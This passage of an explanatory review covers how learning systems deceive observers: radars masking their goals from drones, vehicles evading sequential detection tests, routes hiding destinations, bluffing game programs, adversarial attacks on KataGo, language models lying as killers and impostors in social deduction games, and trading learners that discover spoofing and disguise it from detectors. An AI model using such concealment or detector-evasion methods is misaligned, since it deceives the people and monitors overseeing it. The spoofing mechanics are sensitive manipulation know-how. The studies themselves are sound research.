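Both radars use their full budget of 1 each time. Each of Radar A's responses would have exceeded the budget when it chose the other, so its choices are consistent with a single goal. Maximising total precision, $U = \beta(1) + \beta(2)$, would produce both choices. The inequalities hold with $u_1 = u_2 = 2$ and $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 2$.

When radar B chose (0, 1), it could have had (1, 0) for half its budget, and when it chose (1, 0), it could have had (0, 1) for half its budget. The inequalities become $u_2 - u_1 \le -0.5\lambda_1$ and $u_1 - u_2 \le -0.5\lambda_2$. Adding them gives $0 \le -0.5(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, which is impossible because both $\lambda$s are positive, so no goal that rises with precision is consistent with radar B's choices.

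With more probes, a standard optimisation program does the checking. Fifty probes give about 2,500 inequalities in 100 unknowns, which is a small problem for a computer. Many scoring rules lead to the same choices, so the result is a set of possible goals, but that set can still give exact predictions. Suppose the drone sends radar A a third probe, (0.5, 1.25). The choice (2, 0) is still within the radar's budget, and every other choice now within budget would have left part of the budget unused at $\alpha_1$. If the radar has a consistent goal, it must therefore choose (2, 0) again, so the drone knows in advance that the radar will put no effort into measuring vertical movement.

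### Giving up performance to hide a goal

A radar that always makes its best choice tends to satisfy these inequalities comfortably. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, measure this with a margin $M$, which is roughly how far the true goal is from failing the test. They treat a goal with a large margin as one that the observer can identify with more confidence. The radar therefore looks for the least costly set of responses that reduces the margin by a chosen fraction $\eta$:

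$$\min_{\beta_1,\dots,\beta_K}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(U(\beta_k^*) - U(\beta_k)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad M(\beta) \le (1-\eta)\,M(\beta^*)$$

$U$ is the radar's true goal, $K$ is the number of probes, $\beta_k^*$ is the best response to probe $k$, and $\beta_k$ is the response the radar actually sends. Each response must stay within budget. Setting $\eta$ to 0 gives no concealment, and setting it to 1 gives full concealment.

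For example, Radar A's goal is total precision. Its best responses score 2 each, and its true goal passes with a margin of $2 \times (2 - 1) = 2$. Suppose it answers the two probes with (1.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 1.6) instead. Both still cost 1, but each scores only 1.8. With $\lambda$ kept at 2, the margin falls to $2 \times (1.7 - 1) = 1.4$. This lowers the radar's performance by 10% and its margin by 30%.

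At the extreme, the radar answers both probes with (0.67, 0.67), which reduces the margin to zero and lowers its performance by a third. The drone learns little because the radar no longer reacts to how the drone moves. These responses still pass the test, but they fit a different goal, such as measuring both directions equally well. The drone might then attribute that goal to the radar.

How far a system must depart from its best responses to hide its goal depends on what the goal is. Pattanayak and colleagues simulated 50 probes against a radar that maximised the sum of the squares of its precisions, and against another that maximised the sum of their square roots. For the same degree of concealment, the first radar had to depart only about a tenth as far as the second.

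### Concealment from a noisy observer

A real drone would measure the radar's transmissions imperfectly, so even a radar with a consistent goal might seem to fail the test. To allow for this, the drone calculates the smallest correction that would make the measurements pass. It concludes that the radar has no consistent goal only if that correction is larger than noise would normally explain. At a significance level of 5%, the drone has at most a 5% chance of wrongly reaching that conclusion about a radar whose actual responses fit a goal.

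In a companion paper, *Meta-Cognition* (2022), Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry simulated this with 20 probes and three directions of movement. The radar balanced its loss of performance against the chance that its true goal would fail the noisy test.

| Weight on concealment | True goal fails (5% level) | Performance loss | True goal fails (20% level) | Performance loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
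| 1 | 11% | 0.001 | 36% | 0.02 |
| 100 | 25% | 0.005 | 61% | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 68% | 0.043 | 79% | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 74% | 0.077 | 83% | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 93% | 0.05 | 100% | 0.4 |

The best possible score in this set-up is about 1.2 per probe, so a loss of 0.043 is about 4% if it is an average per probe, and much less if it is a total over all 20. The last two losses at the 5% level are out of order, since the radar gained more concealment with a smaller loss. The search program probably found a poor solution at a weight of 10,000, because it can guarantee only a local optimum.

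Pattanayak and colleagues found that concealment is harder with noise than without it, because an observer that allows for errors also overlooks small deliberate deviations. The 5% test allows larger deviations than the other test, so the radar has to deviate further to fail it.

The percentages probably overstate how often the observer would wrongly conclude that the radar has no goal. They give the chance that the radar's true goal fails the test, but the observer doesn't know that goal and checks whether any goal fits, so a wrong goal may pass even when the true one fails. The simulations also don't measure how well the drone could predict the radar's next response, which it must do to jam the radar.

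In these studies, the radar has the advantage of knowing which test the drone uses and how noisy the drone's measurements are. It also sees the whole series of probes before planning any of its responses, whereas in a real encounter it would have to answer each probe before seeing the next. Pattanayak and colleagues relax some of these assumptions. They give a limit on how much worse the concealment gets when the radar doesn't know the drone's measurement errors, and another of their papers, *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), covers a deceiver whose own information is noisy. But the drone never considers that the radar might be hiding its aims.

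### Deceiving an observer that is suspicious

*Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control* (Kim, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies a moving vehicle that tries to deceive an observer. The observer suspects deception and sees the vehicle's whole path. Linear-quadratic control is a standard way of steering in which the vehicle's next state depends linearly on its current state and controls, and each error adds a penalty that grows with its square. The vehicle has to follow a planned speed while keeping the total penalty as low as possible. It also adds small nudges to its position, which don't help with the task but corrupt whatever the observer tries to infer from the path.

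The deceiver chooses a pattern of nudges in advance and adds a term to its cost that rewards following it:

$$J = J_{\text{task}} - w\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log L_T\big], \qquad L_t = \frac{P(\text{path up to time } t \mid \text{full pattern of nudges})}{P(\text{path up to time } t \mid \text{no nudges})}$$

$J_{\text{task}}$ is the expected cost of the task, $T$ is the final time and $w$ is the intensity of the deception. $L_t$ is a likelihood ratio. A value of 10 means a vehicle following the full pattern is ten times as likely to produce the observed path as an honest one. Subtracting the logarithm of $L_t$ from the cost leads the vehicle to follow the pattern more closely. This makes the deception easier to detect, so the deceiver has to keep $w$ small.

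The observer runs a sequential hypothesis test. It updates $L_t$ after every observation instead of waiting for a fixed number, and stops when the evidence is strong enough either way. It declares deception if $L_t$ reaches an upper threshold, declares the vehicle honest if $L_t$ falls to a lower one, and otherwise keeps watching. The thresholds depend on the error rates it will accept:

$$\text{upper} = \frac{1-b}{a}, \qquad \text{lower} = \frac{b}{1-a}$$

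where $a$ is the accepted chance of accusing an honest vehicle and $b$ is the accepted chance of clearing a deceptive one. Kim and colleagues set both to 1%, so the observer needs odds of 99 to 1 in either direction.

Kim and colleagues simulated runs of 20 time steps. With $w = 0.04$, the evidence was above the upper threshold at any given step in less than 2% of 20,000 simulated runs. The chance of detection over a whole run could be higher, but in a separate set of 500 runs, almost none ever reached the threshold. In an example with $w$ at 0.2 or more, the evidence did reach it. They also derived a mathematical guarantee, but it is very loose. For $w = 0.04$, it shows only that the chance of detection at each step is below 90%.

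Part of this success comes from how the observer frames its question. It compares no nudges with the full pattern, but at $w = 0.04$ the vehicle follows only a weak version. For movement in one dimension, the average change in $\log L_t$ at each step is

$$\frac{b_t^2 - (b_t - f_t)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $b_t$ is the nudge the vehicle makes, $f_t$ is the nudge in the full pattern, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the random disturbances, 0.05 in the simulations. Suppose the full nudge is 0.5. A vehicle that makes it adds 2.5 to the logarithm on average, and two such steps are enough to pass the upper threshold of 4.6. A vehicle that makes a tenth of it lowers the logarithm by 2.0, so after about three steps the observer will typically declare it honest. Whenever the nudge is closer to zero than to the full pattern, more observations make the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

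Kim and colleagues call their observer the worst case for the deceiver because it knows the pattern, but an observer that also tested for weaker versions of the pattern would be more dangerous. The evidence would then tend to favor the correct conclusion, though it might build up too slowly for the observer to reach that conclusion in 20 steps.

Kim and colleagues have shown that the observer usually fails to notice the deception, but not that the deception misleads it about anything else. They haven't yet measured how far the nudges distort the observer's estimate of the vehicle's goal, and they leave the case in which the observer reacts for later work.

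### When the observer adapts

An observer that suspects concealment can choose probes that distinguish between possible aims. Suppose one radar maximises total precision and another cares only about sideways movement. Both answer the probe (0.5, 1) with (2, 0), so a drone that only repeated that probe could never tell them apart. The probe (1, 0.5) separates them, because the first radar answers (0, 2) and the second (1, 0). *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) describes the same effect in games, where players with different goals can behave identically against one opponent but differently when the opponent changes strategy. In its experiments, actively choosing interactions helped to recover the players' goals.

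A drone that chooses better probes can still be deceived, because a radar that recognises those probes can change its responses too. Pattanayak and colleagues suggest treating the contest as a game in which the drone moves first and the radar responds. They did not solve the game, partly because it may have no single stable solution in which each side plays one fixed strategy.

The clearest experiment with an observer that learns concerns routes. A truck carrying cash, for example, may want to hide which of several depots it is heading for. A common model of the observer compares the route so far with the best route to each destination $g$:

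$$P(g \mid \text{route}) \;\propto\; P(g)\,e^{-c_g}$$

$P(g)$ is how likely the observer thought destination $g$ was before seeing any moves, and $c_g$ is how much the moves so far waste if the truck is going to $g$. If depots A and B were equally likely at first, and the moves so far waste nothing on the way to A but 2 units on the way to B, the observer puts the chance of A at 88%. The truck can hide its destination by choosing moves that are about equally good for several depots, but only while the observer keeps using the same model.

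Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, let the observer retrain after every trip. Their maps were grids of up to 100 squares on a side, with five possible destinations. The observer was a neural network that had learned from honest routes. It saw roughly the first half of each trip and guessed the destination, then saw the full route and the true destination. The deceiver saw the probability the observer had given each destination. They ran this 400-trip experiment 100 times.

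A method that planned ambiguous routes without adapting worked well at first, because the observer had never seen such routes. Its advantage faded as the observer learned them. A deceiver that adjusted after every trip also became less effective, because it was always responding to the observer's last guess, and the observer had retrained by the next trip.

Cao and colleagues tried to overcome this lag by having the deceiver anticipate the observer's learning. After each trip, their program adjusts its routes to make the observer less sure of the true destination. After every second trip, it also works backwards through the recent adjustments to find a better starting point for the next ones. This deceiver kept the observer's confidence in the true destination lower than any other method did throughout the 400 trips, though its routes were slightly longer. When the program took this backward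 step after every trip instead of every second one, it performed about as badly as the simpler deceiver.

In a further test, pirates used the observer's best guess to intercept the traveller. The researchers took the deceivers and observers as they were after 50, 200 and 400 trips and ran 100 trials with each. Captures became more frequent for every method as the observer gained experience, but rose most slowly for the deceiver that anticipated the observer.

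If trips to all five destinations begin in exactly the same way, a rival cannot tell from the first half of a route where it ends, however much the rival retrains. However, a shared beginning may require a long detour for some destinations. Similarly, the radar that responds identically to every probe hides its aims but tracks less well.

Both sides also got unusually good feedback in this experiment. Cao and colleagues gave the deceiver the observer's exact probabilities after each trip, whereas a real convoy would see at most where an ambush was waiting. The observer always learned the true destination, which it needed for retraining. A convoy that hid its arrival would deny the observer this information, and might slow its learning more than a cleverer route would.

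## Do learning systems find deceptive strategies by themselves?

The radars, vehicles and trucks in those studies hid their aims because researchers wrote concealment into their objectives. Game-playing programs usually get a reward only for winning, yet many have learned to bluff. They learn to bluff because the best strategy in many games with hidden information includes it, as a very small version of poker shows.

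### Why bluffing pays

Two players compete for a pot of 1. The bettor holds either the best hand or nothing, with equal probability, and knows which. The caller holds a middling hand that beats nothing and loses to the best hand. The bettor can check, in which case the players compare hands at once, or bet 1. After a bet, the caller can fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in 1 as well.

Suppose a fraction $x$ of the bettor's bets are bluffs. A caller who calls a bluff wins the pot and the bet, 2 in all. A caller who calls the best hand loses 1. The average gain from calling is therefore

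$$2x - (1-x) = 3x - 1$$

which is zero when $x = 1/3$. If the bettor bluffs in more than a third of its bets, the caller should call every time, and the bluffs lose money. If the bettor bluffs in fewer, the caller should fold every time, and the bettor could have won more pots by bluffing more.

The caller's rate follows in the same way. If the caller calls with probability $c$, a bluff wins the pot of 1 when the caller folds and loses 1 when the caller calls:

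$$(1-c) - c = 1 - 2c$$

This is zero when $c = 1/2$. If the caller calls less often, the bettor gains by bluffing with every worthless hand, and if the caller calls more often, it loses too much to strong hands. When one third of bets are bluffs and the caller calls half of them, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The bettor reaches one third by betting all its best hands and half its worthless ones.

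The bluffs themselves earn nothing on average, but they raise the bettor's winnings by getting its best hands called. A bettor known never to bluff wins only the pot with its best hands, or 0.5 per deal on average. If it also bluffs, the caller pays an extra 1 half the time against a best hand, so a best hand earns 1.5 on average and the average per deal rises to 0.75.

A bet raises the chance that the bettor has the best hand from 50% to 67%. Even a caller who knows the bettor's exact strategy can't be more certain than that, because the strategy doesn't reveal which bets are bluffs. Larger bets deserve less trust because more of them should be bluffs. For a pot $P$ and a bet $B$, the right share of bluffs is $B/(P+2B)$, or 40% when the bet is twice the pot.

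### How self-play produces bluffs

In self-play, a program plays against copies of itself and shifts towards the choices that do best. Many poker programs use a version called counterfactual regret minimisation. At each decision, the program calculates how much more it would have won with each alternative, adds this to a running total for that choice, and favours the choices with the highest totals.

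In the small game, suppose the bettor starts by never bluffing and the caller by always folding. Every worthless hand then adds 1 to the total for bluffing, since a bluff would have won the pot. The bettor therefore starts to bluff, without the programmer having to tell it what a bluff is. Once bluffs make up more than a third of its bets, the caller's totals begin to favour calling, which makes bluffing costly. The two strategies may keep swinging, but their averages approach one third and one half.

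Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, used this approach to beat four leading professionals at two-player Texas hold'em in 2017, over 120,000 hands. Its successor Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019. But a Texas hold'em player can hold only 1,326 different pairs of cards, and these methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows.

In the board game Stratego, players hide the ranks of their pieces until two pieces fight. DeepMind's program DeepNash learned the game in 2022 by playing about 5.5 billion games against itself. *Stratego Master*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that DeepNash moved weak pieces as if they were strong and vice versa. Its makers cautioned that "bluff" and "deception" might refer to mental states that DeepNash can't have (Guinness, *Here's how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego*). Defining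 deception by its effects avoids this problem, because an opponent who avoids a weak piece has made a mistake that benefits DeepNash.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on a public website. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) points out that most top players had left that site by then, and that the opponents didn't know they were playing a program. The opponents therefore had no reason to look for habits they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it.

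### Better bluffers in 2025 and 2026

Sokota and colleagues built a stronger program, Ataraxos. In a 20-game match against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in Stratego's history, it won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer had three weeks, was paid for each win or draw, and was told that the program would not adapt to him. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash.

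Training penalises Ataraxos for choosing too predictably, and the penalty gradually shrinks. When the researchers reduced it too quickly, the program improved fast at first, then stopped learning and was often easy to exploit. Ataraxos deceives its opponent and also tries to work out what the opponent is hiding. A second network learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from how they have moved. Before each move, Ataraxos draws many possible arrangements from these guesses and plays out its options against each.

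Human players found Ataraxos's pieces unusually hard to identify from their movements. It used some common bluffs less than people do, but used others that people consider far too risky. These are the players' impressions, since the researchers didn't count the bluffs or measure how many games the bluffs won. The results in Barrage, a version of Stratego with 8 pieces a side in which bluffing matters more, are consistent with those impressions. Ataraxos beat three of the four top-ranked players there, including Niemeijer by 31 wins to 14 with 5 draws.

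A program can also bluff without learning to do so through self-play. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that plays Fog of War chess, where players see only the squares their pieces can move to. On each turn, Obscuro samples a few hundred of the positions that fit what it has observed and calculates approximate equilibrium strategies for both sides. The calculation includes positions that the opponent might wrongly think are real. Some earlier programs for similar games assumed that the opponent could see everything, which removes any reason to bluff.

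Obscuro won 16 of 20 games against the top-ranked human. It sometimes chooses its move at random, because an opponent can exploit a predictable player, but it never chooses among more than three moves. In a 1,000-game match, it scored 70% against a version without that limit. Its calculation is approximate, so some of the moves it gives a low probability are probably mistakes, and the harm from occasionally playing them outweighs the benefit of surprise.

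The newest result is for Generals.io, a real-time war game in which players can't see most of the map. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained for seven days on four graphics processors and rewarded only for winning. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. These scores measure skill at a game with hidden information, but not how much of that skill is deception.

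A program can play millions of games, far more than even the best human player can, and learn from each one what its opponent gets wrong.

### An attacker that beats only one kind of opponent

The fullest test of this idea used Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Both players can see the whole board. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning, then searches ahead. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches for each move.

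Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, which couldn't learn from its losses. The attacker used KataGo's network to predict its replies but couldn't see inside the network. Because the attacker began with random play and would have lost every game to the full program, the researchers first trained it against early, weaker versions, then gradually moved to stronger ones that searched further. The attacker learned an adversarial policy, a way of playing that exploits one opponent's errors.

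The first successful attack exploited the scoring rules. The attacker left a few doomed stones in KataGo's territory. When KataGo seemed to have won, it passed, the attacker passed too, and the game ended. Under the computer rules, the doomed stones kept that territory from counting. This attack won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games that followed.

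A new attacker trained against the repaired version of KataGo found a deeper weakness. The attacker places a small group of stones that KataGo surrounds, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring. Then it slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. Training this attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
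|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo already plays much better than any human. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good home equipment. More search helps because KataGo may look far enough ahead to find the capture, but the attacker learned to set traps that become inescapable more moves before the capture. The researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits and gave it 1 billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

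KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often changed its estimate only one move before losing the ring of stones. In one game, it could have saved the ring as late as move 188 with a move that a beginner might find. When the researchers broke a ring by changing the colour of a single stone, KataGo's evaluation changed sharply, although the true state of the game was almost the same. The network therefore seems to misjudge rings in particular, and ordinary games contain very few of them.

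The attacker plays badly. It gives up most of the board, and in the game that the researchers analysed in detail, KataGo had a large lead before move 10. The plan works only if the opponent lets the ring be captured, and even a novice usually notices the danger. The attacker lost to a novice on the research team and ranked at about novice level after more than 2,300 games on a public server. Ataraxos also fitted one opponent too closely when its search was free to move far from its trained strategy. It learned to exploit quirks of its own simulated opponent, and its rating against other players fell below its rating without search.

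Once the weakness is known, a person can exploit it without a computer's help. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games, then won 14 of 15 against a strong KataGo-based program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones, a lead that would make a human professional practically unbeatable. The trained attacker did much worse against programs it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It kept predicting KataGo's replies, whereas the expert could adjust the plan to each opponent.

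### A blind spot or a false belief

A bluff works because the caller can't see the bettor's cards, and better reasoning doesn't reveal which bets are false. It is like a decoy that matches a real vehicle in every way the sensor can measure. In the Go attack, KataGo has the full board position but evaluates it wrongly, so the attack is closer to adversarial camouflage.

Both can count as deception under the functional definition in *AI Deception*. KataGo estimates that it is winning, plays sensibly given that estimate, and loses to the player whose moves encouraged it. The survey uses the term "sustained deception" for a false belief that persists over many steps and benefits the deceiver. But for much of a game, KataGo does have the better position. Its estimate is wrong about its own future play, because it won't defend the ring in time. The estimate becomes wrong about the board itself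 only once the ring can no longer escape.

The difference affects which defences work. An observer facing bluffs can gather more information, as a Stratego player does by attacking an unknown piece with a low-ranking one. More information about the board would not help KataGo, which needs a better network. Opponents also learn to call a bettor that bluffs too often, while the Go attacker can use the same trap in every game until someone retrains the victim.

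### Three attempts to close the blind spot

KataGo's developer began retraining it in December 2022, using a mild form of adversarial training. At first, 0.08% of its practice games started from positions where a ring of stones was under attack, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the May 2023 version, playing without any search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original attacker.

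The attacker also trained further against the retrained versions, and then won 47% of games against the May 2023 version at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then attacked two later versions and tested two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

| Victim | New attacker's win rate | Victim's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
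| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| A program with a different kind of network | 78% | 65,536 |

The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the victims used different amounts of search and the attackers trained for different lengths of time. All four attacks used rings. By the May 2024 version, the developer had added positions from the previous attacks to the training, but an attack with larger, more elongated rings still beat it.

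Another attacker found a trick that didn't involve a ring. It led the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones where a rule against repeating positions stopped it from recapturing. The attacker won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, which is more than enough search for superhuman play, but won less often when KataGo searched further. The moves this rule forbids are marked directly in the input to KataGo's network, so it had the necessary information.

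In each round of the nine-round defence, KataGo trained against the latest attacker, then a new attacker trained against the improved KataGo. After each round, KataGo could usually beat every attacker it had already met, at least with some search, but it still lost to new variants that looked almost the same to a human. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence did increase the computing power needed for a successful attack.

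KataGo uses a convolutional network, and its developer had suggested that such a network might learn to judge groups by a local rule that fails on large ones. For their last defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer instead. It had the same weakness, so convolutional networks can't be the whole explanation.

Self-play is a likely cause. A program that practises against copies of itself gains little by building rings, and if it misjudges one, so does its opponent. Neither copy exploits the mistake, so training doesn't correct it. Practice can leave gaps in a program's knowledge of simpler games too. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) describes experiments with Nim, a matchstick game for which mathematicians know the best move in every position. Learning patterns was not enough to teach a program to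 play it properly.

Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a wider variety of opponents, or using methods like those behind DeepNash, but they haven't shown that either would remove the weakness. The May 2024 version seems to be the latest that researchers have publicly tested against a newly trained attacker. Later versions may be harder to beat, but their results against old attackers can't show whether they are, since earlier versions withstood old attackers and then lost to new ones.

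### Language models with secret roles

Language models can deceive in words as well as moves. Researchers test this with social deduction games, in which some players have secret roles and the others try to identify them. The simplest way to score deception is to count false statements, but this rewards lies that nobody believes. In the small poker game, a player that bluffs in 60% of its bets deceives more often than one that bluffs in a third of them, but a good caller will beat it because it bluffs too often.

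O'Gara's *Hoodwinked* (2023) measured deception by its results in a game. Several language models had to find a key and escape from a house, while one had the secret task of killing the others. After a killing, the survivors discussed whom to expel and then voted. The killers often denied the crime and accused someone else, and this affected the votes. More advanced models did better as killers in 18 of 24 comparisons. Their actions before the discussion didn't seem to explain the difference, which suggests that they argued more persuasively.

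Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a version of the video game *Among Us*, in which impostors try to kill the crew without being identified. They gave each model two chess-style ratings, one for winning as an impostor and one for winning as a crew member. Models trained with reinforcement learning were considerably better at deceiving than at detecting deception. However, the ratings depend on the other players, so a model can get a high impostor rating because the crew is easy to deceive.

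These games are weaker evidence than Stratego that learning systems find deception by themselves. The instructions give the model a role that is hard to play without lying, and its training text contains many human descriptions of lies, bluffs and murder mysteries. In Stratego, Ataraxos started from random moves and had no human games to copy.

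## What happens when trading algorithms deceive each other?

Trading programs read one another's orders to predict prices, so a trader can profit by placing orders that mislead them. An electronic exchange keeps an order book, a public list of offers that nobody has accepted yet. A bid is an offer to buy shares at or below a stated price, and an ask is an offer to sell at or above one. The exchange makes a trade when the bid price is at least as high as the ask price. A trader can cancel an order any time before it trades.

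Many programs compare the two sides of the book. If traders are bidding for $B$ shares and offering $A$, the imbalance is

$$I = \frac{B - A}{B + A}$$

A positive value means that more shares are wanted than offered, and prices tend to rise afterwards. With 500 shares bid and 500 offered, the imbalance is 0. Now a trader who wants to sell adds bids for 1,500 shares, intending to cancel them:

$$I = \frac{2{,}000 - 500}{2{,}000 + 500} = 0.6$$

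A trader can place large bids that it intends to cancel. A program that buys when bids outweigh offers will then buy, which pushes up the price. The trader sells at the higher price and cancels the bids. The US Commodity Exchange Act outlaws this as spoofing, which means making a bid or an offer "with the intent to cancel" it before anyone accepts it.

A false bid, unlike a counterfeit satellite signal, is a valid order that anyone can accept until its owner cancels it, so it can cost the deceiver money. In *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading*, Tao, Day and colleagues (2020) use a small example to work out when this risk is worth taking. A trader wants two shares. One is on offer at 10 and the next at 11, so buying now costs 21. A moment later, all prices will rise by 1 with probability $p$ or fall by 1 otherwise, so waiting costs $19 + 4p$ on average.

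The trader can also wait while displaying a false offer to sell one share, which lowers the chance of a rise to $p'$. With probability $q$ somebody accepts the offer, and the trader loses 1 on average replacing that share. The expected cost is then

$$19 + 4p' + q$$

If prices were equally likely to rise or fall, waiting honestly would cost 21. A false offer that lowers the chance of a rise to 40% changes the cost to $20.6 + q$, where $q$ is the chance that somebody accepts the offer, so it saves money only if $q$ is below 40%. Spoofers therefore tend to place false orders slightly away from the best price, where other traders can see them but are less likely to accept them.

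### Who loses when one trader spoofs

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) simulated a market to see who gains and loses from spoofing. The market had 500 traders that compared the market price with their own valuation of the stock, 500 that placed random orders around such a valuation, and ten fast programs that predicted prices from the order book. One more trader followed a spoofing script. It bought shares, placed large bids just below the best one, moved them up as the price rose, then sold its shares and cancelled the bids.

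Byrd simulated 1,160 market days. The scripted trader was honest on 200 of them and spoofed on the rest, varying the size and position of its false bids. Spoofing hurt the ten programs that read the order book, and larger false bids hurt them more, up to a limit. The program with the fastest connection to the exchange lost the least. The other thousand traders did slightly better than without spoofing.

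Byrd suggests that the programs that read the order book had been exploiting these traders and no longer could. But his figures show that most of those programs lost money even when the experimental trader was honest. It seems more likely that the misled programs bought too high and sold too low, often in trades with the other traders.

The scripted spoofer gained less than 4% of what the readers lost. Byrd reports averages per trader, which add up to a total loss of about 2.4 million dollars a day for the ten readers, while the spoofer made about 89,000 dollars. Nearly all the rest went to the thousand traders who ignored the order book.

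### A learner that discovers spoofing

Byrd then replaced the script with a reinforcement learner whose reward was its trading profit minus a small charge for each request to the exchange. Like the learning radars, it kept a running estimate of how well each action worked, but with separate estimates for different situations, such as holding shares or having unfilled orders. It could buy at once, bid slightly below the current price, sell, cancel its bids, refresh them or do nothing.

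A restricted version that could only buy, sell or wait made a modest profit. The full version learned to spoof, although its reward did not refer to false orders, and with most bid sizes it earned more than the scripted spoofer. It occasionally had huge losses, which Byrd attributes to other traders accepting its false bids.

Spoofing was fairly easy to discover in this market, because the learner distinguished at most 128 situations, had only six actions, and faced ten programs that always relied on the order book. Still, all six actions were ones that honest traders use. An earlier model in *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) gave the learner ready-made manipulative actions, so it can show whether spoofing is profitable but not whether a program would discover it on its own.

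To discourage spoofing, Byrd trained a neural network to recognise it from sequences of twenty order actions, using the scripted spoofer as its example. The recogniser gives each sequence a score $\Theta$ between 0 and 1. Byrd used the score in two ways. The first reduces the learner's reward $r$ for a profitable sale:

$$r' = r\,(1 - \Theta)$$

A profit of 1,000 dollars with a score of 0.8 therefore counts as only 200. The second makes the learner less likely to choose an action that would make its recent history look like spoofing, without changing the reward. The table gives average daily results in dollars.

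| Learner | Its profit | Result for each slower order-book reader | Average recogniser score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can only buy, sell or wait | 405 | −1,776 | 0.00 |
| All actions, no recogniser | 61,764 | −756,587 | 0.76 |
| Recogniser reduces rewards | 19,987 | −86,130 | 0.07 |
| Recogniser steers choices | 21,871 | −83,964 | 0.04 |

Byrd concludes that the last two learners made good profits without learning to spoof. But the order-book readers lost nearly 50 times as much to them as to the restricted learner. The learners may have misled the readers in milder ways that the recogniser didn't score as spoofing. Byrd acknowledges that he equates spoofing with a high score from the recogniser, and that the recogniser can discourage only behaviour it recognises.

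### When the spoofer learns to look honest

A spoofer can try to avoid detection by imitating a market maker, a trader who offers to buy and sell at the same time and earns the difference between the two prices. Honest market makers also cancel most of their orders because they must update them whenever the price moves.

Wang and Wellman (2020), in *Market Manipulation*, set up a contest between a spoofer and a detector that both learn. One network, the generator, alters a spoofer's stream of orders to resemble a market maker's. A second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the altered streams from genuine ones. In each round, the discriminator trains on the latest altered streams, and the generator then adjusts the orders to evade it. Wang and Wellman use a simulated market to measure how well the altered orders still manipulate the price, since the disguise is useless if the orders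 no longer mislead anyone.

The generator produced orders that followed a particular market maker's habits and looked quite different from the original spoofing. Wang and Wellman propose using these disguised orders to train detectors on forms of manipulation that nobody has yet seen in a real market.

A disguise can weaken the deception. If the spoofer in the earlier example adds 500 shares of offers to its 1,500 shares of false bids to look more like a market maker, the book has 2,000 shares bid and 1,000 offered, and the imbalance is 0.33 instead of 0.6. If the spoofer matched its bids and offers exactly, the imbalance would stay at 0.

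Detectors also have trouble with false orders spread over several prices. Lin and Yang (2025), in *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning*, inserted such orders into the records of three Nasdaq stocks. Their best detector found 95% of the manipulation, but only 40% of its alerts were correct. If spoofing is rarer in real markets than in their test data, an even smaller share of its alerts would be correct there.

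### How easily can an order book be spoofed?

Public market data usually don't show who placed an order, so an outside observer can't match a cancelled bid with a sale by the same trader. In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) instead ask whether each order could have helped a spoofer. They trained a small neural network on bitcoin and ether orders from the Coinbase exchange. It predicts the price movement over the next second from the size, age and position of recent orders.

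For a bid of size $Q$ at distance $\delta$ from the best price, they then calculate how much it would help someone who wants to sell 100 dollars' worth:

$$\Delta C(Q,\delta) = \mathbb{E}[\text{cost without the bid}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost with the bid}]$$

The second cost includes the risk that somebody accepts the large bid. If $\Delta C$ is positive, the bid would have benefited a spoofer on average, and the program marks it as suspicious. The same calculation works in reverse for large offers.

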